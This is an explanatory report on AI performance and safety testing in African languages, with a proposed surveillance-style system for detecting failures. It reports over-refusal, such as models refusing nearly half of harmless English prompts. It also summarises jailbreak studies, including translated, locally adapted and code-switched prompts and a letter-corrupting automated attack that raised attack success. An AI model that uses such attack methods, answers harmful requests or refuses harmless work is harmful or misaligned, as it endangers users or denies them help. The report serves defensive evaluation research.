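On AfroBench-Lite, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across the 14 African languages. The gap depended heavily on the task. At recognising what a user wanted, such as to freeze a bank account, GPT-4.1 scored 88 in English and 84 in the African languages. In mathematics, it scored 82 in English and 60 in the African languages.

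The earlier GPT-4o had averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. The gap shrank from 19 points to 14, mostly because the English score fell. The average for the African languages rose by only one point.

Models have improved since then. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested how well they label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, in nine African languages. Given no examples, GPT-4o averaged 72.3%, the newer GPT-5.2 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2%. In Efik, a language of south-eastern Nigeria, GPT-5.2 scored 56%, barely better than GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80%. A user could gain more by switching to another company's model than by waiting for an upgrade. But the task tests grammar, so a good score does not show that a model would answer a medical question correctly.

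Results on general knowledge are higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 42 languages. Not counting Arabic, nine of the 42 are African, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa (also called Nyanja). Even if the model scored 100% in the other 33 languages, its average in these nine would still be 72%. GPT-4.1 scored 60% on the knowledge questions in AfroBench-Lite. The two tests use different questions, but the improvement is probably real.

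The 42-language average does not show how large the remaining gap is. If the other 33 languages averaged 96%, the nine African ones would average about 87%, but if all 42 did equally well, there would be no gap. Anthropic first included an assessment of the gap between English and several low-resource languages in February, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An early warning system would need such figures for every language and every new model, because the 42-language average would fall by less than half a point if a new version did 20 points worse in Igbo and the same in every other language.

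### Speech

Typed tests leave out the many people who speak to their phones. Evaluators usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

*WAXAL* (2026), which presents a large collection of African speech recordings, reports the following rates for two widely used systems, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, before any further training.

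| Language | Whisper large-v3 | MMS-1B-all |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 83% | 15% |
| Amharic | 138% | 30% |
| Luganda | 103% | 38% |
| Fula | 90% | 49% |
| Oromo | 101% | 64% |

Whisper was practically useless in all five languages, while MMS was fairly good in Lingala. Further training cut Whisper's error rate in Lingala to 28%. Word error rates can make a transcript look worse than it is, because a word with one wrong letter counts as entirely wrong. MMS got 38% of words wrong in Luganda but under 8% of characters, so a reader could probably work out much of what the speaker said.

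These rates come from FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, and people asking for help seldom sound like that. Several newer tests are more realistic or cover more languages. *WaxalNet* (2026) tests spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, and *PazaBench* (2026) is a large test of speech recognition for low-resource African languages. *Afri-MCQA* has spoken as well as written questions, so it can test both whether a model recognizes the words and whether it answers correctly.

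*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested current speech models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on unscripted recordings with background noise from ten fields, among them health, agriculture and government. The models still performed poorly in these conditions. All three researchers work for Intron Health, a company with a commercial interest in African speech recognition. The test also checks numbers and names separately, which matters in a clinic. If speech software gets the name or dose of a drug wrong, a model working from the transcript may give a sensible answer to the wrong question, and a typed test would not reveal the problem.

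## What have safety tests in African languages found?

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence. They do most of this training and testing in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Hausa. Researchers call a prompt that gets past a model's safety training a jailbreak. The person who writes one wants a harmful answer, unlike the nurse who only wants a discharge note translated.

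*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of jailbreaks in African languages. The researchers started from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, and prepared five sets of prompts in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba.

| Set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, with their Western names and settings |
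| Translated, harmless | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
| Adapted | 100 | The harmful prompts, moved to African settings before translation |
| Locally written | 343 | New harmful prompts by writers in Nigeria; translators changed the details to suit each region |
| Code-switched | 343 | The locally written prompts in a mix of English and the African language |

The total is 986 prompts in each language except Xhosa, which has no code-switched set. Software produced the first translations, and native speakers corrected them. Akinode and colleagues discarded locally written prompts that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, refused too easily.

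### Fewer refusals, more deflections

Akinode and colleagues gave the prompts to 16 models. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge model, in place of a human, to classify each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection. In a refusal, the model explicitly declines. A harmful answer gives the user what they asked for. A deflection does neither, usually because the model has not understood the request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

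On average, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, with increases for all but one of the models. Attack success rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, increasing for ten models and falling for six.

The models look almost as safe in African languages as in English if only attack success is counted, but an attack can fail because the model does not recognise the request as dangerous. For example, a model asked in Igbo for help with a pension scam might reply with a confused paragraph about something else. A later version that understands Igbo better might refuse, or it might help. With locally written Amharic prompts, both outcomes became more common between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.3. Such deflections fell from 50% to 27%. Refusals made up most of the difference, but harmful answers also rose, from 13% to 18%.

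Responses to the harmless prompts support this explanation. The eight models with published results deflected an average of 13% of these prompts in English and 28% in six African languages, so people with innocent questions also get more irrelevant answers in those languages. The same models refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in English, perhaps because many of those prompts contain alarming words.

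Some deflections have other causes. The judge's instructions also covered incomplete and evasive answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, deflected 22% of harmful prompts even in English, which it surely understands.

To check the judge, native speakers labelled 1,500 answers that five models gave to the same 50 harmful prompts in six languages. Three people labelled each answer, and the majority decided the label.

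| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected | GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 34% | 39% | 61% |
| Igbo | 27% | 22% | 51% | 58% |
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% | 57% |

The models refused only 15% of harmful requests in Amharic, compared with 62% in Swahili, even though Amharic and Igbo had the lowest attack success rates in the table.

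Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Amharic script is the cause. Models split Amharic into many more pieces than languages written in the Latin alphabet. But the script can't be the whole explanation. According to the judge, nine models deflected an average of 7% of the translated harmful prompts in Amharic, slightly less than in Hausa. For the locally written prompts, the average was 37% in Amharic and 17% in Hausa. Both sets used the same script, so something about the local prompts, or their translation into Amharic, must also have raised the deflection rate.

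### How reliable is the judge?

GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 65% of the answers overall. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 (an Anthropic model), did only a little better, at 70% and 68%. The native speakers also found the task hard. In 36 of the 250 Amharic cases, all three chose different labels, and Akinode and colleagues left such cases out when calculating agreement.

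The two sets of results hint at which way the judge errs, which an agreement rate does not show. Native speakers found harmful answers in 33% of their sample, while the judge found them in about 18% of the same five models' answers to the full set of prompts in the same languages. The 50 prompts in the sample may have been harder than the rest, but if they were typical, the judge is missing many harmful answers and the true attack success rate in African languages is well above 17.2%. The size of the gap between English and the African languages is also uncertain, because nobody labelled the English answers by hand.

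Native speakers earned 20 cents per label, so all 4,500 labels cost about 900 dollars. That is affordable for one study, but checking every new version of every model would become expensive.

### Does an African setting make attacks more successful?

The small change in average attack success also hides a large difference between types of prompt. These average attack success rates cover the nine models with detailed results and exclude Xhosa, because one model has no detailed results for it.

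| Harmful prompts | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 6% | 15% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Locally written | 22% | 20% |

With the translated prompts, attacks succeeded more than twice as often in the African languages as in English, and the success rate rose for eight of the nine models. With the locally written prompts, attacks succeeded slightly less often in the African languages. The overall average weights the two sets equally, so the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

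Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests made only of translated prompts underestimate the risk to African users. The table supports this, since the adapted prompts succeeded more often than the translated ones. But adaptation made an even bigger difference in English, where attack success rose from 6% to 17%. The adapted prompts are more detailed than the originals, and the added detail may matter more than the African setting. Developers may also have trained their models on JailbreakBench, which has been public since 2024, in which case any rewriting would help the attacks succeed. Adapting the same prompts to, say, Polish settings would show whether African settings in particular make a difference. The locally written prompts are harder partly because GPT-5.2 had already filtered out the easy ones.

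Mixing English with an African language in the prompts lowered average attack success by between 1 and 8 percentage points for the six models in the main comparison, although earlier research had suggested that code-switching could weaken a model's safety training. Deflections also fell, presumably because the English words helped the models understand. Deliberately disguising the prompts was much more effective. An automated attack that corrupts some of the letters in a prompt raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 12% to 30% on the locally written prompts, averaged over English and the seven African languages.

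### Are newer models safer?

Newer models generally resisted attacks better than older ones in the African languages. Average attack success in these languages fell from 23.5% for GPT-4o to 9.3% for GPT-5.2, and from 31.5% for Grok-3 to 11.6% for Grok-4.3. Deflections roughly halved in both cases. But between Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, attack success fell from 26% to 15% in English and rose from 16% to 17% in the African languages. A developer that tested only in English would have reported an improvement that African users did not get.

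The choice of model within one company can matter as much. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's larger models, had a slightly lower attack success rate in African languages than in English. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 14% in English to 33% in African languages. Smaller models are usually cheaper, so a clinic or start-up with little money could easily end up using the less safe one.

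*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and Alabi also led the readiness report that ranked African languages for safety testing. Their co-authors include Segun, who led the 2025 proposal for an early warning system. The new dataset draws on that proposal for its categories of harm.

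Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to write scenarios set in African countries and, for each one, two harmless and two harmful prompts. They chose it partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations, which left about 1,000 test prompts in each language. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rated each tested model from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the risk and how good its language was.

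| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 97 | 99 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88 | 83 | 93 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88 | 69 | 74 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 32 | 74 | 8 |

The best model lost only two points for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lost 44. The scoring makes weak models look much worse here than in TukaBench. Azime and colleagues give no credit for "incidental non-assistance", their term for answers that avoid harm only because they are garbled or irrelevant. An attack success rate counts the same answers in the model's favour.

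OpenAI makes both the judge and the top-scoring model, and a judge may favour models from the same company. However, Azime and colleagues had few alternatives. When they tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, 71% of its judgements on harmful prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the figure was 36%, compared with 5% for the same kind of prompts in English. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost all of its judgements on the African-language prompts.

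Human reviewers accepted between 87% and 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Agreement in TukaBench was far lower, at 57% to 80%. The newer judge may well be more accurate, but the methods also differed. The reviewers were shown the judge's label and asked whether they agreed, while the native speakers in TukaBench had to choose a label themselves, which makes disagreement much more likely.

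Weak models can also improve with training in the right languages. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on prompts from their dataset paired with suitable answers. Its safety score rose from 50 to 69 in the African languages and from 78 to 84 in English. They tested it on scenarios that were not in the training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers, although the same process produced both sets of scenarios.

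Developers also publish some safety results by language. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports harmless responses to 97.84% of prohibited requests, with "minimal differences" across seven languages. One of the seven is Arabic, so the set can include few of the languages in these studies. If a garbled answer counts as harmless, the figure has the same weakness as an attack success rate. None of the independent studies described here tested how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 responds to harmful requests in African languages.

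### Why do studies disagree about attack success?

In TukaBench, average attack success barely changed between English and the African languages. Two smaller studies seem to show large rises.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six older models with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 of the prompts from existing tests and wrote the other 228 for Nigeria, on subjects such as ethnic stereotypes and election lies. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 30% of the answers, judging separately whether each was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

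| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Pidgin | Attack success, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 both had very low attack success rates in Yoruba. Gemini understood 92% of the prompts and refused more than half, so its low rate is good evidence of safety. Qwen3's rate was lower, but it understood only 8% of the prompts and refused 1%, so its rate provides almost no evidence of how it would behave if it could read Yoruba.

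Attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin, although GPT-4o mini's five-point rise is too small to be meaningful with 120 scored answers per model and language. In Yoruba it rose for only two models and fell for four. The claim in the study's summary that attack success increased for most models in the Nigerian languages is therefore true of Pidgin but not of Yoruba. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so most models understood it much better than Yoruba, which made them more able to give a harmful answer.

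The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% for understanding the English prompts, but 72% for the Yoruba ones. Since it refused 47% of the English prompts, the scorers may have counted some refusals as failures to understand. They evidently did not do this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% of the English prompts but scored 98% for understanding.

The most dramatic figures come from *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a small test of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Of these studies, only *LSR* includes Igala, which has about two million speakers.

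There were only 14 prompts per language, so the margin of error for Igala is about 25 percentage points either way. The English prompts asked for harmful information directly, whereas many of the others presented the request as history, folklore or fiction, which could account for part of the fall. The scoring software looked for English refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually have missed a polite refusal in Yoruba. It also had no category for deflections and counted as compliance any response it didn't recognise as a refusal. Faruna acknowledges the small sample and the problem with the software. The paper defines its measure of lost refusals as a proportion of the English rate, but the published values are simple differences between the two rates. For a fall from 90% to 35%, it gives 0.55 instead of 0.61.

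The three studies do agree that models refuse less often in African languages. All six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested refused fewer prompts in both Yoruba and Pidgin than in English. When a model answers a prompt it would have refused in English, the result depends mostly on how proficient it is in the language. A strong model in Swahili, or a weaker one in Pidgin, may be proficient enough to give a harmful answer, while a weak model in Yoruba often produces nonsense. A single average across models and languages can therefore rise or fall without any model changing.

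### Can filters catch what the models miss?

Many services run a second model, called a guardian or moderation model, that checks conversations for harmful content. If a chatbot is unreliable in Igbo, this filter might catch its mistakes. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models, eight of them specialised filters, in Akan, Chichewa, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

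The material began as difficult questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project. GPT-5 turned a selection of the English questions into policies, each with five to eight rules about how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote pairs of conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put everything into the African languages.

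The tested models decided whether each conversation broke the policy. Abdullahi and colleagues graded the models by F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Model | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
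| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |

Nearly every model did worse in the African languages. The low scores are worse than they look, because a filter that flagged every conversation would score 67 if about half of them break the policy, as writing them in pairs implies. Most models did better when the policy stayed in English, so a service could get somewhat better results by not translating its policy.

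Some languages have very few tests. After Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations, 2,307 test conversations remained, including 435 in Swahili but only 74 in Luganda and 39 in Chichewa. Four native speakers checked 20 examples each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, to set the quality threshold, but nobody did this for the other six languages.

AfriGuard also shows that specialised filters are weak in African languages. Nearly half of those that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53 or lower at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, where guessing would give about 50. General models from the large companies did much better, but even the best scored below 60 at choosing the type of harm from a list of ten, and almost all failed to recognise ethical risks and risks to society as a whole. Native speakers agreed on these labels almost perfectly, and in Wolof all three chose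 the same category every time, which is suspiciously high agreement for a choice among ten. Azime and colleagues then trained their own filter on African-language data, and it did about as well as models up to 30 times its size. A small filter is useful where computing power is scarce.

### A collection of attacks that worked

The GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, ran a competition with Zindi, an African data science platform, that produced another collection of harmful prompts. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* contains 4,216 tests. The organisers chose them from 42,329 submissions by 320 participants, as meganomaly (2026) describes in *Final Scores Are Live*, a post on Zindi's website.

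The organisers first removed incomplete entries and duplicates. Several judge models then scored each attack on whether it was valid, whether the model had really failed, whether the participant had labelled it correctly, and whether it was more than trivial or reflected local culture. Finally, the attack had to work again when the organisers repeated it, much as a disease laboratory confirms a case. None of the other studies here required a failure to be repeated before counting it.

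The final collection covers 18 African languages, but Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo account for 78% of the tests. The ten least represented languages together account for at most 5%, or about 210 tests. Harmful instructions and illegal activity are the most common risks. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7%, or about 325 tests, so the collection is one of the few places to look for failures that could hurt a patient.

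The organisers kept about one submission in ten, but this is not an attack success rate, because they removed duplicates as well as attacks that failed. The tests also do not measure the behaviour of well-known chatbots. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists the models that participants could attack, which are mostly small ones built for African languages, such as InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. To find out how many of the 4,216 failures also occur in the models that most Africans use, someone would have to run the same prompts on those models and have native speakers check the answers.

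## Could shared definitions and reference laboratories work for AI tests?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic with nonsense, one research team records a deflection, another gives the model no credit for safety, and a third counts the answer as compliance, so nobody can combine their results. Health authorities dealt with the same problem through case definitions, reference laboratories and external quality assessment. Each has a plausible equivalent for AI, but all three need more native speakers and more prompts than most existing tests have used.

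### A graded definition of failure

A definition modelled on the one for Ebola could have three levels.

| Level | What counts |
|---|---|
| Suspected | An automatic score marks an answer as harmful or wrong, or a user reports it |
| Probable | The same version of the model fails again in at least two of three further attempts at the same request |
| Confirmed | At least two of three native speakers, who have not seen the automatic score, call the answer a failure under a written guide |

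The native speakers would record "harmful" and "not understood" separately, so that a model does not look safe just because it cannot read Amharic. An answer they clear would become a non-case, and an answer on which all three disagree would stay unresolved.

One weakness of this draft is that a judge model's repeated mistake can produce a probable case. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on safety tests that government AI institutes ran together in ten languages. One answer in Swahili began "Samahani, siwezi...", which means "Sorry, I can't...", but the judge model recorded that the tested model had not refused. In a test that treats every non-refusal as a failure, this answer would be a suspected case. On further attempts, the tested model would probably refuse again and the judge would probably misread it again,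 which would make the case probable. Swahili speakers would then quickly clear it.

Repeating a request shows whether a model behaves consistently, but the same judge model will repeat its mistakes. The second level should require a different judge model, preferably from another company. The written guide should also require reviewers to read each answer to the end, because in the same Swahili tests, one model's answer contained a refusal to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself.

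A more serious problem is that some failures would never become suspected cases. Japanese reviewers checked 400 answers from each of two models and found 81 unacceptable answers from one and 30 from the other. The judge caught 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, and it never flagged an answer that the reviewers accepted. Across the ten languages, the judge most often disagreed with people when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Health workers use a broad definition of a suspected case so that they miss few patients, but this judge applied a narrow one. Evaluators could set the judge to flag more answers, and native speakers should read a random sample of the answers it passes.

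### Which harms mean the same everywhere?

Reviewers also have to agree on what is harmful. MLCommons, the industry consortium that supported the readiness report on African languages, has drawn up definitions for its safety test suite, AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12 categories of hazard into physical, non-physical and contextual groups. Contextual hazards are harmful only in some settings. The definitions apply to a model's answer, not to the prompt. For most crimes, an answer may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it.

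Ghosh and colleagues apply the same definitions everywhere and acknowledge that these follow American cultural norms. For African languages, sharing some definitions and adapting others would make more sense.

| AILuminate category | Definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm | Shared | The harm depends little on where the user lives |
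| Sex-related crimes | Shared, with local prompts | Slang and euphemisms differ |
| Non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, privacy | Shared core, with local rules | Laws differ |
| Hate | Shared principle, with local groups and insults | The same word can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another |
| Specialised advice on health, law, finance and elections | Local | Correct advice depends on local services, laws and procedures |
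| Sexual content | Chosen for each service | A service for children needs stricter rules |

Canadian reviewers ran into the legal problem when they assessed Cantonese answers for Vij and colleagues. One of the prompts testing whether a model would help people infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Likewise, a prompt about copying a Nigerian novel could be a valid test in one African country and not in another.

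The definition of hate also needs care where people vote largely along ethnic lines. AILuminate allows an answer to demean people for their political affiliation but not for sensitive personal characteristics, and in such places an insult to a party's supporters may be understood as an insult to an ethnic group. A shared definition can still work if local experts supply the examples. For AILuminate, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

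AILuminate's rule for medical advice would be the most dangerous to adopt unchanged. An answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Reviewers are told not to check whether the advice is true, so an answer that recommended insecticide for an infection could pass if it also included advice to see a doctor. An early warning system for clinics would have to check the facts, even though checking medical facts in dozens of languages is much harder than checking for a disclaimer.

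### Who could confirm a failure?

The closest thing to a group of reference laboratories is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya is the only African member. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

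Vij and colleagues describe the network's second joint test. The institutes compared two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran the tests and wrote a common guide for reviewers. A judge model scored the answers, and each institute had people check those in the languages it knew.

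On average, the reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and both did worst on jailbreaking. In Swahili, the gap between the models reached 31 percentage points in one category. Both models are now old, so the exercise is more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about current models.

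The judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and no more than 5% in Swahili. The Swahili figure may understate the real disagreement. According to the Japanese team, reviewers could see the automatic scores while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In the third exercise, the organisers kept the automatic scores off the reviewers' main sheets. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Swahili, two judge models disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers in an average of 39.6% of cases. Hiding the scores cannot explain the whole increase, because the tasks were harder and the organisers had changed both the judges and the tested models.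 The increase is still a good reason to require that native speakers confirm a failure before they see the automatic score.

Human reviewers also disagree. Four Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts on the same answer, and some changed their minds when they saw it again. In another case, English and French answers gave similar information about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough to be harmful. Confirming a failure therefore requires several reviewers, and the guide needs worked examples of borderline answers.

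The joint tests show that institutes in different countries can share prompts, instructions and scoring. But Swahili was the only African language in either one, and neither was set up to confirm failures that outsiders reported. A reference laboratory for Hausa or Amharic would need computers, access to the models and, most of all, a trained panel of speakers, with medical or legal experts to judge some answers.

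### How good are the judges?

Researchers often don't check judge models in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers had no direct check, including one that scored answers in Yoruba. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan languages in the collection. The review covered a single archive as it stood in November 2025, so it leaves out newer studies such as TukaBench.

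A judge that works well in one language may not work in another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and its instructions in each language. The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also recommends comparing automatic scores with human ones on a representative sample. This guidance covers tests of ability rather than refusals or jailbreaks, but the same advice makes sense for safety tests.

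External quality assessment could do this. A coordinator could collect 400 Hausa answers from several models, half of them judged failures by a panel of native speakers. The coordinator would send the answers without their labels to everyone who tests models in Hausa, then publish how many failures each evaluator caught and how many good answers each wrongly flagged. With 200 failures, the score of an evaluator who caught 90% of them would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The answers should include polite refusals, warnings followed by instructions, and garbled text. They should also change every round, because African laboratories scored best in the round that reused old bacteria.

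Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts in both Hausa and Wolof, but the judge is much better at Hausa. If evaluators collect 1,000 answers in each language, each set contains 100 real failures.

| | Hausa | Wolof |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Real failures flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Good answers flagged by mistake | 45 | 135 |
| Reported failure rate | 13.5% | 19.5% |

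The model seems to fail almost one and a half times as often in Wolof as in Hausa, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. If native speakers checked only the flagged answers, the model would instead look safer in Wolof. They would confirm 90 failures in Hausa and 60 in Wolof, because the judge missed ten failures in Hausa and 40 in Wolof.

The native speakers therefore need to read some of the answers the judge passed. If they read 200 of the 805 unflagged Wolof answers, they should find about ten failures, which would suggest about 40 among all 805. That estimate could easily be off by 20 either way, but it would still show that the judge was missing many failures.

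The correction formula for disease tests would also recover the true rate of 10% in both languages if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. However, a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is scoring. In the Swahili fraud tasks that Seah and colleagues describe, the same judge disagreed with human reviewers on 22% of one model's results and 53% of the other's. An annual check with old answers could therefore misstate a judge's accuracy on a new model. It would be safer for native speakers to label a random sample in every test. NAAIMES suggests prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of automatic scores.

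### When is a worse score an alarm?

Even with a perfect judge, chance would affect the results. If a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. A 15% failure rate for the next version would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an evaluator needs about 680 prompts per model version. TukaBench has 886 harmful prompts in most of its languages, but half of them are adapted or code-switched versions of the other half, so they provide less information than 886 unrelated prompts. Tracking each type of harm separately would take about 680 prompts per type.

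Evaluators need fewer prompts if they give both versions of the model the same ones and compare the answers. If the new version fails where the old one succeeded on 7% of all prompts, and succeeds where the old one failed on 2%, about 280 prompts are enough to detect the decline. Repeating 100 prompts five times is less useful than writing 500 different ones, because repetition evens out random variation in the model's answers but cannot show how the model handles requests outside the set.

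Testing more languages makes a false alarm more likely. If evaluators test 25 languages and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 72%, assuming the tests are independent. But the tests may share a judge, and an update to that judge could shift the scores in many languages at once. When alarms go off in 20 languages on the same day, evaluators should check the judge before attributing the alarms to the model.

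A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If each language has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across all 25 falls to about 5%. But each language then needs about 1,340 prompts per version instead of 680.

Retesting takes less work. Evaluators could keep the 5% threshold for the first test and then retest only the flagged languages with new prompts. When nothing has changed, they would retest one or two languages per round on average. If an alarm requires both tests to show a change, the chance of a false alarm in any of the 25 languages is about 6%. However, if each test detects 80% of real rises, both will detect only 64% of them, so the first test should flag languages fairly readily.

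The labels would not be very expensive. Testing 25 languages with 680 prompts each produces 17,000 answers. If the judge flags 13.5% of them, native speakers would check about 2,300, and reading another 200 unflagged answers per language would add 5,000. With three labels per answer, at the 20 cents per label that Akinode and colleagues paid, labeling would cost about $4,400 per model version. Recruitment, training, translation and medical experts would cost extra, and finding reliable reviewers in 25 languages may be harder than paying for their labels.

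These thresholds are for failures that always occur at some level. For rare and serious failures, a single confirmed case should be enough to act on, as it is for cholera. For example, one confirmed translation of "antibiotic" as "insecticide" should prompt a warning to clinics.

### Keeping some tests secret

Scores can also improve because a model was trained on the test. Akinode and colleagues released TukaBench's prompts and human labels under an open licence, which lets other researchers check and extend their work. However, the prompts can then end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. A later model might refuse those prompts but still comply with similar ones, so its score would improve but African users would be no safer.

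MLCommons tries to prevent this by dividing AILuminate's 24,000 English prompts at random into two equal sets. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. The official grades come from the other set, which is confidential. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, it may have learned the test.

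MLCommons also keeps its judge models secret. A developer who had them could use them to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe. Developers who break the rules risk a permanent ban from the benchmark.

Even a held-back set of prompts may not stay secret. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally have to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders would find it hard to check compliance. A held-back set therefore needs a steady supply of new prompts, which is hard to provide in languages that have few to begin with.

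Keeping a test secret also makes its errors harder to find. Native speakers were able to correct the Hausa sentences in FLORES-200 because the dataset was public. The people running an African test suite could publish part of each set, let independent speakers review the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release old prompts after replacing them. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the retired prompts and correct the affected scores.

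## How are AI failures reported, and why do so few reports come from Africa?

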